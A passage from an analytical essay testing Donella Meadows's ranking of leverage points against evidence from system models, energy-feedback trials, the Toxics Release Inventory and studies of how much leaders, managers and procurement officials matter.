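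Meadows could still say that newcomers change little if they leave the information, rules and goals as they found them. This is a substantive claim, but it is false for the supply chain in the beer game, where better players cut costs under unchanged rules. In practice, her pessimism about replacing people rests on the belief that most newcomers fit in. There are decent grounds for this belief, since Lieberman's foremen came to think like managers, and an organisation that wants growth is unlikely to promote someone who opposes it. However, Meadows does not estimate how often newcomers fit in, beyond saying that exceptions occur "very occasionally". The exceptions do not undermine her claim about a clerk or a junior manager, but for a post with power over rules, the claim depends on who is likely to get the job and what they mean to do with it.

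### Effect and effort

Meadows called the list tentative and its order "slithery", and said that every item had exceptions. She wrote that years of knowing the list had not given her extraordinary power to change systems, and that she tried whatever she could, up and down the list. She also warned that the higher a leverage point is, the more the system resists changing it.

This last caveat makes it uncertain what the ranking measures. A lever is useful because a small effort produces a large result. If higher points have larger effects but also take more effort, the ratio of effect to effort might rise, fall or stay the same. *Unlocking and accelerating transformations to the SDGs*, a 2023 review of research on the United Nations' development goals, defines shallow points as fairly easy to change but with little effect, and deep points as difficult to change but potentially transformative.

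Suppose a campaign has the money for one attempt. A higher pollution tax would cut the harm by 10 units and has a 50 percent chance of passing, so the expected reduction is 5 units. Changing the industry's goal would cut the harm by 100 units but has a 2 percent chance of success, so the expected reduction is 2 units. The tax is the better choice, even though changing the goal would have ten times the effect if it succeeded. By the same reasoning, dismissing one official could be a campaign's best option, even if the effect is small, when it takes far less effort than a new law.

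Meadows's ranking does not treat the difficulty of changing something consistently. Delays "would be a high leverage point", she writes, except that people can seldom change them. She admits that resizing a buffer can work like magic, but ranks it low because most buffers are physical and hard to alter. She then raises the objection that paradigms may be harder to change than anything else and should therefore come last. She answers that nothing about a paradigm is physical or expensive, and that one person can change their mind in a millisecond, but grants that societies resist changes to their paradigms more than any other change. Under a single standard, either delays and buffers would rank higher or paradigms would rank lower.

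A fair reply is that deep changes last. *Towards a collaborative interdisciplinary systems approach to urban food system transformation* (2025), a study of how to improve what people in cities eat, accepts that deeper changes meet more resistance from established interests and need many people to act together. But it argues that they remove the pressure on a system to return to its old ways. A cafeteria manager who puts healthier meals at the front of the counter may put the old ones back if sales drop. If the manager's employer no longer judges the cafeteria by its profit, that pressure disappears. This seems right, though governments and owners also reverse goals.

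### What researchers have done with the list

The most widely used revision comes from David Abson and colleagues, who in 2017 condensed the twelve points into four groups of three. Dorninger, Abson and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage points for sustainability transformation*, set them out as follows:

- Parameters (items 12 to 10) cover numbers, buffers and physical layout.
- Feedbacks (9 to 7) cover delays and both kinds of loop.
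- Design (6 to 4) covers information, rules and self-organisation.
- Intent (3 to 1) covers goals and paradigms.

They also give a reason for the order, which Meadows only hints at. Each group limits what people can do with the one below. A system's intent shapes its design, its design determines what feedback people get, and the feedback determines which parameters they can or should adjust. Ives, Abson and colleagues (2018), in *Reconnecting with nature for sustainability*, use protected land as an example. A government can increase the protected area, which is a parameter. Ives and colleagues call such increases crucial, but they expect more from giving other species a right to persist, or from a society that aims to respect nature instead of exploiting it.

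The argument explains why a system's goal may limit how far a parameter can change. A minister in a government devoted to growth, for example, can protect only so much land. But changing the goal won't necessarily have the larger effect in a given case, because the parameter may still be far from its limit. If the government protects 5 percent of its land and would tolerate 20, it could protect four times as much without changing its goals. Changing a parameter can also change the goal, since people who visit a new reserve may come to value it and vote for more.

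Dorninger and colleagues used the four groups to find out where researchers look for solutions. They searched for empirical studies of food and energy systems published from 1990 onwards, narrowed 1,906 results to 301 studies, and classified the interventions each study examined or proposed. A study could count in more than one group. Parameters accounted for 41 percent, feedbacks for 17, design for 37 and intent for 5. They conclude that researchers neglect the deepest points and should address them much more directly.

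The 5 percent for intent supports their complaint. The 41 percent for parameters is well below Meadows's guess that 95 percent of attention goes to numbers, although she meant public attention and they counted academic papers. Much of the 37 percent for design is less impressive than it looks, because the largest part of it was producing and sharing more knowledge, which Dorninger and colleagues remark that scientists are naturally inclined to suggest.

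The review did find one link between levels and outcomes. Interventions aimed at lower emissions, more efficient technology or new business mostly worked on parameters, whereas more than half of those aimed at new norms worked on intent. But the outcomes were those proposed or reported in the original studies, and nobody compared their size. Because the review didn't measure which kind of intervention works better, we can't tell from it whether researchers are neglecting the strongest leverage points or merely the most difficult ones.

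*How do local authority plans to tackle obesity reflect systems thinking?*, which sorts local governments' plans by Meadows's scheme, keeps eleven of her twelve points because shorter versions of the list can hide important differences. For instance, a single category called "system structure" may contain both buildings and information. Similarly, the 2025 study of urban food puts actors in the parameter group, together with stocks of material and the way a canteen displays its meals. This gives a chief executive the same low potential for change as a meal display and removes the exception for leaders.

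Researchers also disagree about where shallow points end and deep ones begin. Ives and colleagues classify design as deep, so a new rule counts as a deep intervention. *Applying a systems thinking approach to evaluating the effectiveness of Africa's foodborne disease surveillance systems* (2025) draws the line higher and treats items 12 to 4 as shallow. By that standard, most of what Meadows recommends in place of firing people is also shallow.

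Other recent work applies the ranking unchanged. For *Goal alignment and unintended consequences of accountable care* (2025), a study of Oregon's public health insurance for people on low incomes, researchers interviewed 23 staff from 12 of the 13 organisations that run it. Two analysts then matched the responses to Meadows's list. *'Chains of leverage' as way to identify and foster transformative potential* (2026) proposes that analysts sort the parts of a system by depth, then trace how parts at different depths affect one another. This improves on picking a single point and is closer to Meadows's view that the parts all interact, but it still takes the depths from the existing scheme.

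*Stop Using Leverage Points*, an essay by an admirer of Meadows, makes a more basic criticism of the metaphor. It argues that the word "lever" encourages people to act on a system as if its causes ran in a straight line, when they run in loops. The essay describes a development agency that commissioned elaborate maps of feedback loops in an African country. Its researchers picked out the most influential variables and redrew each one as the start of a simple chain of results, which removed the loops the maps were made to show. Someone who fires a manager and expects results to follow makes the same mistake, but so does someone who changes a rule and forgets that people will respond, as Romania's government did when it banned abortion.

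### Ranking control points in computer models

A computer model lets researchers change one thing at a time, so it seems a natural place to check Meadows's ranking of leverage points. Schoenenberger and Tanase (2017), in *Controlling complex policy problems*, did something close to this with Forrester's world model, the forerunner of World3. They treated the model as a network of 64 variables joined by 93 links and gave each variable a control score, which is the share of the network that someone could in principle steer by controlling it alone.

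Seven variables tied for the highest score, 0.44. Five were parameters, including the normal rate of capital investment and the land area. The four lowest, at 0.02 and 0.03, all concerned the quality of life, which affects almost nothing else in the model. Schoenenberger and Tanase raised four of the top seven and each of the bottom four by 10 percent, one per run, and compared the resulting curves by eye. The four from the top group had a large effect on population, while the bottom four had no visible effect. With a 10 percent higher investment rate, population settled through a series of shrinking swings instead of overshooting and declining.

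This looks like a counterexample to Meadows's claim that parameters rarely change behaviour. She could have replied that the investment rate drives a reinforcing loop, and that she had named growth rates in the same model as leverage points. The same number can therefore count as item 12 or item 7, depending on whether it drives such a loop. This makes her ranking more sensible but harder to refute, since an analyst can always move a powerful parameter to a higher item after seeing what it does.

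The study cannot test the leverage points at the top of the list, because Forrester's equations are fixed and nobody inside the model can rewrite a rule or adopt a new goal. The method is also somewhat biased towards parameters. Nothing else in the network influences them, so anyone who wants full control has to set them directly.

Rocha and Crépin (2025), in *Structural controllability and management of cascading regime shifts*, applied related methods to 30 diagrams of regime shifts, which are large, lasting changes in an ecosystem, such as the collapse of a fish stock. In every case, to steer the system, a manager would have to act on some variables inside its feedback loops as well as on outside influences such as fertiliser use. This gives some support to Meadows's emphasis on feedback, but the method identifies everything a manager would need to control and doesn't compare how much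 each item achieves. Also, in the simpler models of pollution and harvesting that they used for simulations, a single parameter was enough to control each system in isolation.

Models that experts build from their own judgment can include beliefs. *Can systems thinking help identify leverage points for scaling up sustainable food systems?* reports on a group of organic farming specialists who mapped what helps and hinders the spread of organic methods. The most influential factor in their map was short-term economic thinking, followed by how far landowners engage with organic farming. The researchers take this as support for Meadows, but the support is weak because influence in such a map depends on the links the experts chose to draw. The map shows that these specialists share her view of what matters. They may well be right, but the researchers did not test what happens when a mindset changes.

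### Whether anyone has tested the order

No one seems to have tested Meadows's ranking. Murphy observed in 2022 that researchers had cited the list thousands of times without formally critiquing or validating it, and that Meadows had offered little support beyond eloquent argument, her experience and comments from colleagues. He also asked whether the points are in the right order. *A Tale of Two Conceptual Tools* (2025), a paper on design, takes up his call to develop the theory further. The 2025 studies of disease surveillance in Africa and health insurance in Oregon apply the ranking as it stands, which assumes it is right. Researchers also have no standard method for identifying leverage points from interviews and diagrams, so two teams could find different ones in the same system.

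A proper test would change several items in the same kind of system, with similar effort, and measure the same outcome each time. The beer game experiments come nearest, although nobody designed them for this. In the study by Croson and colleagues, holding spare stock (a buffer, item 11) steadied orders more than announcing the best ordering rule (roughly a change of information, item 6). In the tests of AI agents by Long and colleagues, replacing GPT-4o mini with a newer model saved far more than giving it either a spending limit (a rule, item 5) or a view of current customer orders.

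Each of these results goes against Meadows's ranking, and in the second, replacing the player worked much better than two kinds of redesign. But these are only a few comparisons from one simple supply chain. The newer model was a much better player than the old one, and most employers cannot count on finding such a replacement. A cleverer rule might also have done more than a spending limit.

Goals may deserve their high rank even there. Training each agent on the costs of its own post made the chain perform worse, while training one model on the experience of all four posts made it perform much better. Some of that improvement may have come from the larger pool of experience, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the goal.

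## Changing what people can see: electricity meters and pollution reports

Nobody has tested Meadows's whole ranking, but there is plenty of evidence about information flows, which she placed sixth. She relied mainly on two cases when she argued that redesign works where blaming people fails. Dutch households that could see their electricity meter used about a third less power than households that couldn't, and American factories reported 40 percent less pollution within a few years of a law that made them publish their emissions.

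### The meter in the front hall

In *Thinking in Systems*, Meadows describes a suburb near Amsterdam with nearly identical houses. For reasons nobody knew, some had the electricity meter in the basement and others had it in the front hall. Each meter had a visible wheel that turned faster as the household used more power. During the energy crisis of the early 1970s, people noticed that some of the houses used one-third less electricity than the rest, although the families were similar and all paid the same price. The houses that used less had the meter in the front hall, where the family walked past it every day.

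A visible meter adds a balancing loop. Someone who wants a lower bill sees the wheel spinning, switches off a heater and sees the wheel slow down. If the meter is in the basement, the household learns the result only when the bill arrives, and the bill doesn't show which appliance was responsible.

The story is poorly documented. In her essay on leverage points, Meadows introduces it with "the story goes" and puts the difference at 30 percent. The only source she gives, in the endnotes to her book, is that someone told her the story at a conference in Kollekolle, Denmark, in 1973. She doesn't name the person, the suburb or any study. The Arab oil embargo began in October of that year, so either she heard the story within weeks of the Dutch noticing the difference, or the embargo became part of it later.

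If the details are right, this is a good natural experiment, because few families choose a house for the position of its meter. But Meadows doesn't say how many houses there were. Suppose the standard deviation of electricity use among similar households is 40 percent of the average. With ten houses of each kind, chance alone would produce a gap of a third or more about one time in 16. With a hundred of each, it would almost never happen. People who notice a gap before looking for its cause can also try many explanations until one fits.

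Similar houses do vary a lot in energy use. In *Movers and Stayers* (1978), Robert Sonderegger compared the gas used for heating in 205 townhouses in Twin Rivers, New Jersey, some where the residents had changed and others where they had stayed. After he allowed for obvious physical differences, the residents accounted for about 71 percent of the remaining variation. They had a large effect even though the structure was nearly fixed. But as in the beer game, ordinary turnover of residents would leave total gas use much the same.

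### Trials of energy feedback

Researchers have tested the idea behind the Dutch story many times. *Information strategies and energy conservation behavior* (Delmas, Fischlein and Asensio, 2013) combined 156 field trials from 1975 to 2012, with about 525,000 participants. The trials tested more detailed bills, displays, advice and comparisons with neighbours. On average, households used 7.4 percent less electricity, but results ranged from a 55 percent cut to an 18.5 percent increase.

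Savings were smaller in the more careful trials. They averaged 2 percent in the 22 trials that had a control group and adjusted for weather and household characteristics, compared with 9.6 percent in 75 trials without such controls. Without a control group, researchers can easily credit changed habits for a drop in energy use that was caused by a mild winter.

A meter in the hall could still save more than 2 percent. Trials that adjusted for household characteristics were much more likely to test comparisons with neighbours, but no more likely to test real-time feedback, which is closer to the spinning wheel in the Dutch meters. The gap between these trials and the others may therefore come partly from the kind of information they tested. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades research reviews, has low confidence in the review by Delmas and colleagues, so its averages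 are best treated as rough.

The largest experiments tested home energy reports, letters that compare a household's electricity use with that of its neighbours. In *Social Norms and Energy Conservation* (2011), the economist Hunt Allcott analysed data from about 600,000 American households that had been randomly assigned to receive the letters or not. The letters reduced electricity use by 2 percent on average. Households in the top tenth of prior use cut back by 6.3 percent, and those in the bottom tenth by 0.3 percent. Allcott estimated that a utility would have to raise its price by 11 to 20 percent to get the same short-run effect.

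The Netherlands has since repeated something like Meadows's story nationwide. The government expected smart meters to cut household energy use by 3.5 percent. According to *De slimme meter uitgelezen energiek* (2016), a report by PBL, the government's environmental research agency, households with the new meters were saving less than 1 percent. Waag's *Smart meter saves less energy then expected* attributes this to the meter being hidden in a closet and a living-room display costing extra. Most households got only a statement every two months. PBL's *Energieverbruiksmanagers in Nederland* (2021) puts the combined saving from the meter and statement at 0.9 percent of gas use.

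Displays did better, saving 2.2 percent of electricity and 6.9 percent of gas in PBL research cited in the *Marktbarometer Aanbieding Slimme Meters*, a survey of the Dutch smart-meter market. According to PBL estimates that the OECD has published in English, feedback was saving 4 petajoules a year nationally by the end of 2019. Two-thirds of that came from statements to more than seven million households and one-third from only 400,000 displays, so a display saved nearly nine times as much energy as a statement, on average. Some of the difference probably arises because people who will pay for a display are likely to be keener to save.

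The result nearest to Meadows's figure comes from the Dutch island of Texel, where Aydin, Kok and Brounen (2015) found that displays reduced electricity use by 18 percent. Their study covered 150 households over two three-month stages, and the effect was stronger among households that were already careful with energy.

Short trials like this one may overstate the lasting effect. Nearly 60 percent of the trials that Delmas and colleagues reviewed ran for three months or less, and savings tended to shrink as trials went on. Edwards (2010), in *Home energy monitors may not cut electricity use*, describes a 15-month Dutch study in which households' savings did not last. MIT's *Study shows how households can cut energy costs*, however, reports that people in Amsterdam lost interest in watching their devices closely after some weeks, but that this was often long enough to change their habits. Allcott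 and Todd Rogers reported in 2014 that when utilities stopped sending home energy reports after two years, the savings faded by only 10 to 20 percent a year.

These studies suggest that occasional reports save a household about 1 or 2 percent, and a display in plain view perhaps 2 to 7 percent. Meadows was right that the position of the information matters, but the likely saving is far less than a third.

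### The Toxics Release Inventory

The American case is much better documented. In 1986, two years after a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, Congress passed a law on the public's right to know about dangerous chemicals. It created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a database in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes what factories release. According to GAO's *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007), facilities that make, process or use more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report each year how much of it they put into the air, water or soil. By 2007 the list had 581 chemicals.

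Meadows writes that emissions dropped 40 percent by 1990 with no law against them and "no fines", only information. She credits corporate shame more than public anger. One chemical company on a list of the ten worst polluters cut its emissions by 90 percent to get off the list.

The companies faced other pressures besides disclosure. They could be fined heavily for failing to report, and some of the chemicals were already subject to federal or state limits. Meadows also qualifies the 40 percent drop in *Dancing With Systems*, where she writes that emissions fell by that much at least as reported, and presumably in fact. The distinction is important because the factories supplied the numbers themselves.

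### Reported and real reductions

A factory can drop out of the inventory without becoming much cleaner. Under the thresholds listed in *Stolen Inventory*, by the campaign group Environmental Working Group, a plant has to report a chemical if it handles at least 10,000 pounds a year. Suppose a plant uses 11,000 pounds of a solvent and releases 1,000 one year, then uses 9,900 pounds and releases 900 the next. Its reported release falls to zero, although it actually released only 10 percent less.

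Bennear (2008) found in *What do we really know?* that up to 40 percent of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts may have come from plants that fell below a reporting threshold and stopped reporting. If the same were true nationally, up to 16 units could still be entering the environment unreported after a reported fall from 100 units to 60, and the real fall could be as small as 24 percent. The thresholds also affect the lists meant to shame companies. When Bennear sorted plants into four groups from cleanest to dirtiest, ignoring the thresholds could put a plant in the wrong group up to 45 percent of the time.

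Reporting thresholds probably don't explain the early national drop that Meadows cites. Congress lowered the threshold for manufacturers from 75,000 pounds in the first year to 25,000 in the third, which should have brought more releases into the inventory and raised the reported total.

Companies can also change how they estimate their releases. Many release figures in the inventory are calculated, as the National Academies noted in a report on tracking chemicals through factories. A plant may take the amount of a chemical it bought and subtract the amount in its products. If it bought 1,000,000 pounds and estimates that 950,000 went into products, it reports a release of 50,000. If it raises the product estimate to 960,000, a change of about 1 percent, the reported release falls by 20 percent. Some corrections are proper. NACWA, an association of wastewater agencies, warned in a 1997 alert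 that companies were reporting acids as released when they had neutralised them and should have reported zero. Fixing that mistake lowers a company's reported releases without changing anything it does.

Substitution is harder to detect. A company that replaces a listed solvent with an unlisted one reports a real reduction, but the new solvent may be just as harmful. Total weight is a poor measure of harm even among listed chemicals, because a pound of one can be far more toxic than a pound of another.

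De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared factories' reported emissions with readings from EPA air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match drops in the readings. A mismatch doesn't prove that a factory misreported, since monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and other sources.

De Marchi and Hamilton therefore tried a second test, which uses only the reported numbers. In many collections of figures that span a wide range, small first digits are more common than large ones. Under Benford's law, the share of figures that start with the digit d is

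log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

so about 30 percent start with 1 and under 5 percent start with 9. People who invent or guess numbers tend to miss this pattern. The reports for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not follow it, and de Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were probably not reporting those two accurately. Crude estimates and rounding can distort first digits too, so the test is better at finding unreliable figures than at finding dishonest ones.

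In 2001 the EPA lowered the reporting threshold for lead to 100 pounds. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014) again used Benford's law and found that the lead figures became more accurate after the change.

The inventory also probably reflects real pollution. Currie and Schmieder (2008), in *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health*, linked reported releases to birth records and found that greater exposure went with shorter pregnancies and lower birth weights, a pattern they would have been unlikely to find if the reports were mostly false.

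### How much disclosure did

Even a real fall in pollution may have causes other than disclosure. The economist Linda Bui studied petroleum refineries, using differences in states' toxics rules and in the regulation of other pollutants, and concluded that disclosure may have contributed to the decline in reported releases but was not the only cause. A refinery that installs equipment to meet one rule can reduce several pollutants at once, so a drop in the toxic releases it reports may result from that rule rather than from publicity.

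The best evidence that publicity had an effect comes from the stock market. Hamilton reported in *Pollution as News* (1995) that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the EPA first released the data. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in *Information as Regulation* (1997) that the companies whose shares fell most that day later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. This suggests that managers responded to investors as well as to shame, but nobody has a convincing figure for how much disclosure contributed to the 40 percent drop.

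A later disclosure rule allowed a cleaner comparison. From the late 1990s, American water suppliers had to give customers a yearly water quality report, but only those serving more than 10,000 people had to mail it. Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 Massachusetts suppliers in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008). They estimated that mailing the reports reduced violations of drinking water rules by 30 to 44 percent. The suppliers already had to meet legal limits, so the reports strengthened existing rules rather than replacing them. Still, the effect is large for a mailed report, and it supports Meadows's argument better than the case she chose.

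The pollution lists and the water reports both mix redesign with blame more than Meadows wanted. A list of the ten worst polluters works by blaming someone. Meadows attributed its effect to corporate shame, which requires managers who mind being on the list and neighbours or investors who hold it against them. Public blame seems to have helped here because the lists and reports named organisations that could reduce the harm and gave a new figure every year.

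### What information needs in order to work

The effects are so uneven partly because people can't always act on what they learn. In the review by Delmas and colleagues, home visits by an energy adviser worked best, lowering use by nearly 6 percentage points more than other kinds of information, while leaflets of tips had no clear benefit. An adviser can point to the old freezer in the garage. Gas displays probably work better than electricity displays because one thermostat controls most of a home's heating, while dozens of appliances use electricity. For poorer households in draughty homes, the obstacle may be the building. Amsterdam750 (2025) describes researchers who visited 167 such households and fitted draught strips, radiator foil and water-saving showerheads along with displays, so it is impossible to tell what the displays achieved by themselves.

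People also need a reason to act. Delmas and colleagues point out that the average American electricity bill was about $110 a month, so a 5 percent saving was worth little more than $5 a month. In their review, trials that offered money for saving energy did worse than the others, perhaps because participants learned how little they stood to gain. Netbeheer Nederland's *Onderzoek realtime data ontsluiting slimme meter*, a study for the Dutch grid operators, also attributes consumers' lack of interest partly to weak financial incentives. In *Better information on residential energy use may deter investment in efficiency*, McCoy and Lyons (2014) found signs in an Irish smart-meter trial that accurate information can even discourage effort. A household that discovers how little it spends on power may reasonably decide not to buy a more efficient boiler. A company that loses millions in market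 value in a day has a much stronger reason to change.

That stronger reason also gives the company more to gain from a flattering figure. A family gains nothing by falsifying its own meter reading, but a factory manager who wants to get off the list of worst polluters can clean up the plant, switch chemicals or revise an estimate, and revising the estimate usually costs the least. Mistakes can also hurt the innocent. The inventory showed a hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland, but when ProPublica reporters investigated, they found that it did not exist.

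According to *TRI Data Quality*, the EPA checks the reports for facilities that show sharp changes in their releases, repeat the same quantities for more than two years, or give very different figures to other EPA programmes. These checks should catch most careless reports, but a manager who lowers an estimate by a believable amount each year could probably pass them all. To catch that, someone the manager doesn't employ would have to take measurements at the factory.

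## How much depends on who holds the post: leaders, managers and officials

The water reports and electricity displays changed what people knew but left the same people in charge. To measure how much the person matters, researchers need cases where someone new takes a post that otherwise stays the same. They can rarely arrange this, so they look for replacements unrelated to the previous holder's performance. Economists have studied leaders who died in office, managers whose agencies rotated them, and officials who worked for several organisations. Their results are the most direct evidence on Meadows's claim about replacing people.

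### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Comparing results before and after a replacement is the obvious way to measure a manager's effect, but it can exaggerate that effect. Suppose a manager's results are pure luck, and the company dismisses anyone whose year falls in the worst tenth. If results follow a normal distribution, those years average about 1.75 standard deviations below the mean. The next year's results will, on average, return to the mean, so the new manager appears to have caused a large recovery that would have happened anyway.

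Political leaders also tend to lose their posts after bad results. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* points out that coups are less likely when growth is good, and that American presidents are less likely to win re-election during recessions. A new leader therefore often takes over when results are at a low point.

Luck also makes a single record hard to judge. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, simulated professional American football leagues in which every coach was equally good. In 62 percent of them, at least one coach had a first season as good as the best in the real league's history. Among real coaches, no record could be clearly distinguished from luck until it covered five seasons.

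Good and bad years also tend to come in runs, so whoever serves during a boom gets the credit. Berry and Fowler found that the identity of the mayor seemed to explain 61 percent of the variation in employment growth in large American cities. They then shuffled the order of each city's mayors at random, so that many years had the wrong mayor. On average, the shuffled mayors also seemed to explain 61 percent.

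### When a national leader dies

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided much of this problem by studying national leaders who died in office. They took 57 such leaders from records of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. All 57 died of natural causes or in accidents, and their countries had economic growth figures for the years around the death. They left out assassinations because a failing economy may provoke them. For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with the five years after, excluding the year of the death.

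A successor can be better or worse, so they tested whether growth changed by more than usual in either direction. Their statistic J is the variance of the changes around deaths, divided by the variance to expect if leaders made no difference. It equals

J = 1 + T × θ² × (1 − ρ) / σ²

where T is the five years, σ is the standard deviation of annual growth, and ρ is the correlation between the quality of one leader and the next. The person effect is θ, the extra annual growth under a leader who is one standard deviation better than average.

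J was 1.31. With σ at 6 percentage points and no correlation between successive leaders, θ is about 1.5 points a year. That is a very large effect, since an economy that grows 1.5 points faster for ten years ends up roughly 16 percent larger. If successors tend to resemble their predecessors, θ must be larger.

But growth barely changed on average after the deaths, falling by 0.1 points. As in the beer game, a random replacement brought no expected gain.

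The effect was stronger in autocracies. For the 29 autocrats, θ was about 2.1 points. For the 22 leaders of more democratic countries, J was 1.00, so growth changed no more around their deaths than at other times. Among the autocrats, Jones and Olken found a strong effect for the nine who ruled without political parties and none for the 15 whose countries had parties.

China is one of Jones and Olken's clearest examples. Its growth averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9 percent afterwards, when Deng Xiaoping moved the country towards markets. This fits Meadows's exception for leaders who change a system's rules or goals. The growth figures can't show how often the other leaders did that, rather than running the same system better or worse. Jones and Olken also found unusual changes in inflation after autocrats died, but no persuasive evidence of changes in trade policy or armed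 conflict.

Fifty-seven deaths is a small sample, and the groups compared within it are smaller still. Finding an effect among autocrats and none among democrats is weaker evidence than a direct comparison showing that the two groups differ. A leader's death can also disrupt a country no matter who comes next. Jones and Olken allowed for this by repeating the tests after skipping two more years. One test gave nearly the same result, but in the other, the probability of so large a result if leaders didn't matter rose from 2 percent to 17 percent.

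*Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) tried to estimate each leader's contribution to economic growth. Few leaders had a statistically significant effect, and those in non-democratic countries were no more likely to have one than those in democracies. The paper also concluded that average growth during a leader's time in office, the measure people most naturally use, is "largely useless" for judging that leader. So leaders can matter a good deal in general even though nobody can say with much confidence which ones did.

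### Real leaders against shuffled ones

Berry and Fowler used every change of leader, which gave them far more data than deaths alone. They calculated how much of the variation in growth coincided with leaders' terms. Then they repeated the calculation 1,000 times, shuffling the order of the leaders within each country but keeping the length of each term. Trends, booms and coincidences should inflate the real and shuffled figures equally, so if leaders differ in their effect on growth, the real order should account for more of the variation.

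For world leaders between 1876 and 2010, the real order of leaders accounted for 27.5 percent of the variation in growth, and the shuffled orders accounted for an average of 24.4 percent. Three of the 1,000 shuffles accounted for more than the real order did. Berry and Fowler used simulations to interpret this gap. They estimated that leaders account for about 24 percent of the variation in growth within countries, and that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth.

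Berry and Fowler's estimate of 1.5 points almost exactly matches Jones and Olken's, but the match may result from an error. Berry and Fowler seem to have multiplied the standard deviation of growth, 6 points, by 24 percent. If the 24 percent is a share of the variance, as such figures usually are, they should have taken its square root first, and the effect would be nearly 3 points. The evidence that leaders differ in their effect on growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of that difference.

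They found no sign of leader effects in the 35 countries that were always democracies. The effects were clear in the 89 countries that switched between democracy and autocracy, and somewhat less certain in the 29 that were always autocracies.

Berry and Fowler applied the same test to other posts. American state governors accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in property crime and in federal aid to their states, but had no detectable effect on income or employment. Differences between Democrats and Republicans did not explain the results. Mayors had no detectable effect on any of six outcomes, including crime. Chief executives of large companies had a significant effect on only one of nine outcomes, how much cash the company held. Coaches mattered more, accounting for about 21 percent of the variation in wins in professional American football and 30 percent in professional basketball.

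The test would often miss an effect that accounted for only 5 percent of the variation, so mayors and chief executives may still make a small difference. Dismissals after bad results could also distort the test. A football coach whose team wins one standard deviation more games is 13 percentage points less likely to leave the following year. An increase of one standard deviation in economic growth lowers a national leader's chance of leaving by only 2.4 points. Berry and Fowler simulated leaders who made no difference but left office at these rates, and the test rarely showed a false effect.

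The small person effect found for chief executives may mean that they have little influence, or that boards choose people who are about equally good. It doesn't show that anyone could do the job. If every airline pilot has passed the same demanding tests, replacing one with another will hardly affect safety, but putting a passenger at the controls certainly will.

### Managers of public offices and hospitals

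National leaders have unusual powers, so studies of ordinary managers are more relevant to Meadows's general claim. Fenizia (2022), in *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector*, used the rotation of managers among Italian public offices to separate a manager's effect from an office's. If output per worker tends to rise wherever a certain manager arrives and fall after that manager leaves, the manager is more likely to be the cause than any one office.

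The offices belonged to Italy's social security agency, and Fenizia had quarterly records for each from 2011 to 2017. She measured an office's productivity as its output, weighted by type of work, divided by its full-time-equivalent staff. A manager one standard deviation better than average raised productivity by 10 percent.

Most of the gain came from older workers who retired when a more productive manager took over. If an office of 20 people handles 1,000 cases a month, and two retire while the other 18 still handle 1,000, output per worker rises by 11 percent. That is a real saving, but the office doesn't serve any more people.

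Fenizia points out that public managers have limited power to fire, promote or reward their staff, yet they evidently still made a difference. Fenizia suggests that letting managers change payrolls directly could bring large further gains. This change of rules would give good managers more room to act, and presumably bad managers as well.

The main risk in this design is that an agency may send its best managers to offices that are about to improve anyway. The results also come from a single agency whose work is fairly easy to count, so a manager's effect might be different in an office that writes policy or inspects factories.

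In *Managers and Public Hospital Performance*, Muñoz and Otero (2025) studied a Chilean reform that changed who ran public hospitals and how much they earned. In an earlier version, Otero and Muñoz (2022) estimated that the reform reduced hospital deaths by about 8 percent. Higher wages and performance pay did not explain the improvement. The reform had replaced older doctors who had no management training with younger chief executives who had studied management, and the fall in deaths came from hospitals where the new executives had this training. These executives made operating rooms more efficient and lost fewer staff.

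This is hard to classify as either redesign or replacement, because the government changed a rule and the rule worked by changing who got the post. A hospital that dismissed its chief executive but recruited in the old way would probably have gained little. Muñoz and Prem (2024) report a similar result for Chilean schools in *Managers’ Productivity and Recruitment in the Public Sector*. After competition for principals' posts increased, the schools appointed more effective principals and their pupils' results improved.

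### Officials who buy for the Russian state

A manager who seems good might simply work in a good organisation. In public procurement, an official buys on behalf of a school, hospital or ministry, and both the official and the organisation influence the price. Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, separated the two influences using records of 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies between 2011 and 2016. They looked only at goods such as medicines and office supplies, and used the wording of contracts to compare prices for nearly identical items.

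Many officials worked with several organisations, and most organisations worked with several officials. Suppose one official pays 90 roubles for a box of paper when buying for a school and 100 when buying for a hospital, while another official pays 110 when buying for the same hospital. The difference between the first official's two prices suggests that the hospital adds 10 roubles, and the difference between the two officials' prices at the hospital suggests that the second official adds another 10. Best and colleagues made thousands of comparisons like these, with an average of about five organisations per official.

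Officials and organisations together accounted for 39 percent of the variation in prices paid. Individual officials accounted for roughly half of that, or about a fifth of the total variation. When an organisation switched to a more effective official, the prices it paid fell sharply. Officials who paid less also tended to have fewer delays, cost overruns and similar problems, so they weren't getting lower prices by accepting worse service.

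Best and colleagues calculated that bringing the worst quarter of buyers up to the level of the 75th percentile would cut procurement spending by about 12 percent, or $10 billion a year. The estimate includes improvements to organisations as well as officials, and it assumes that better buyers are available. The method would give wrong results if officials tended to work for organisations that suited them unusually well, and it can't measure how good officials are at buying things with no standard version, such as a bridge.

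The same study shows that a rule's effect can depend on who applies it. For part of each year, Russia gave certain domestic goods an advantage in auctions. If a foreign-made product won against a Russian one, the supplier received only 85 percent of its bid. This rule lowered prices by 12 percent under the least effective quarter of officials but by only 0.7 percent under the most effective quarter, and prices rose under some of the best officials.

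Best and colleagues attribute this to the number of bidders. Ineffective officials make it costly to take part, for example by requiring large deposits or odd specifications, so few firms compete. The rule gives local firms a better chance of winning, so more of them enter. Effective officials already have plenty of bidders and gain little. In the tests of AI agents in the beer game, a spending limit similarly helped the weakest model most.

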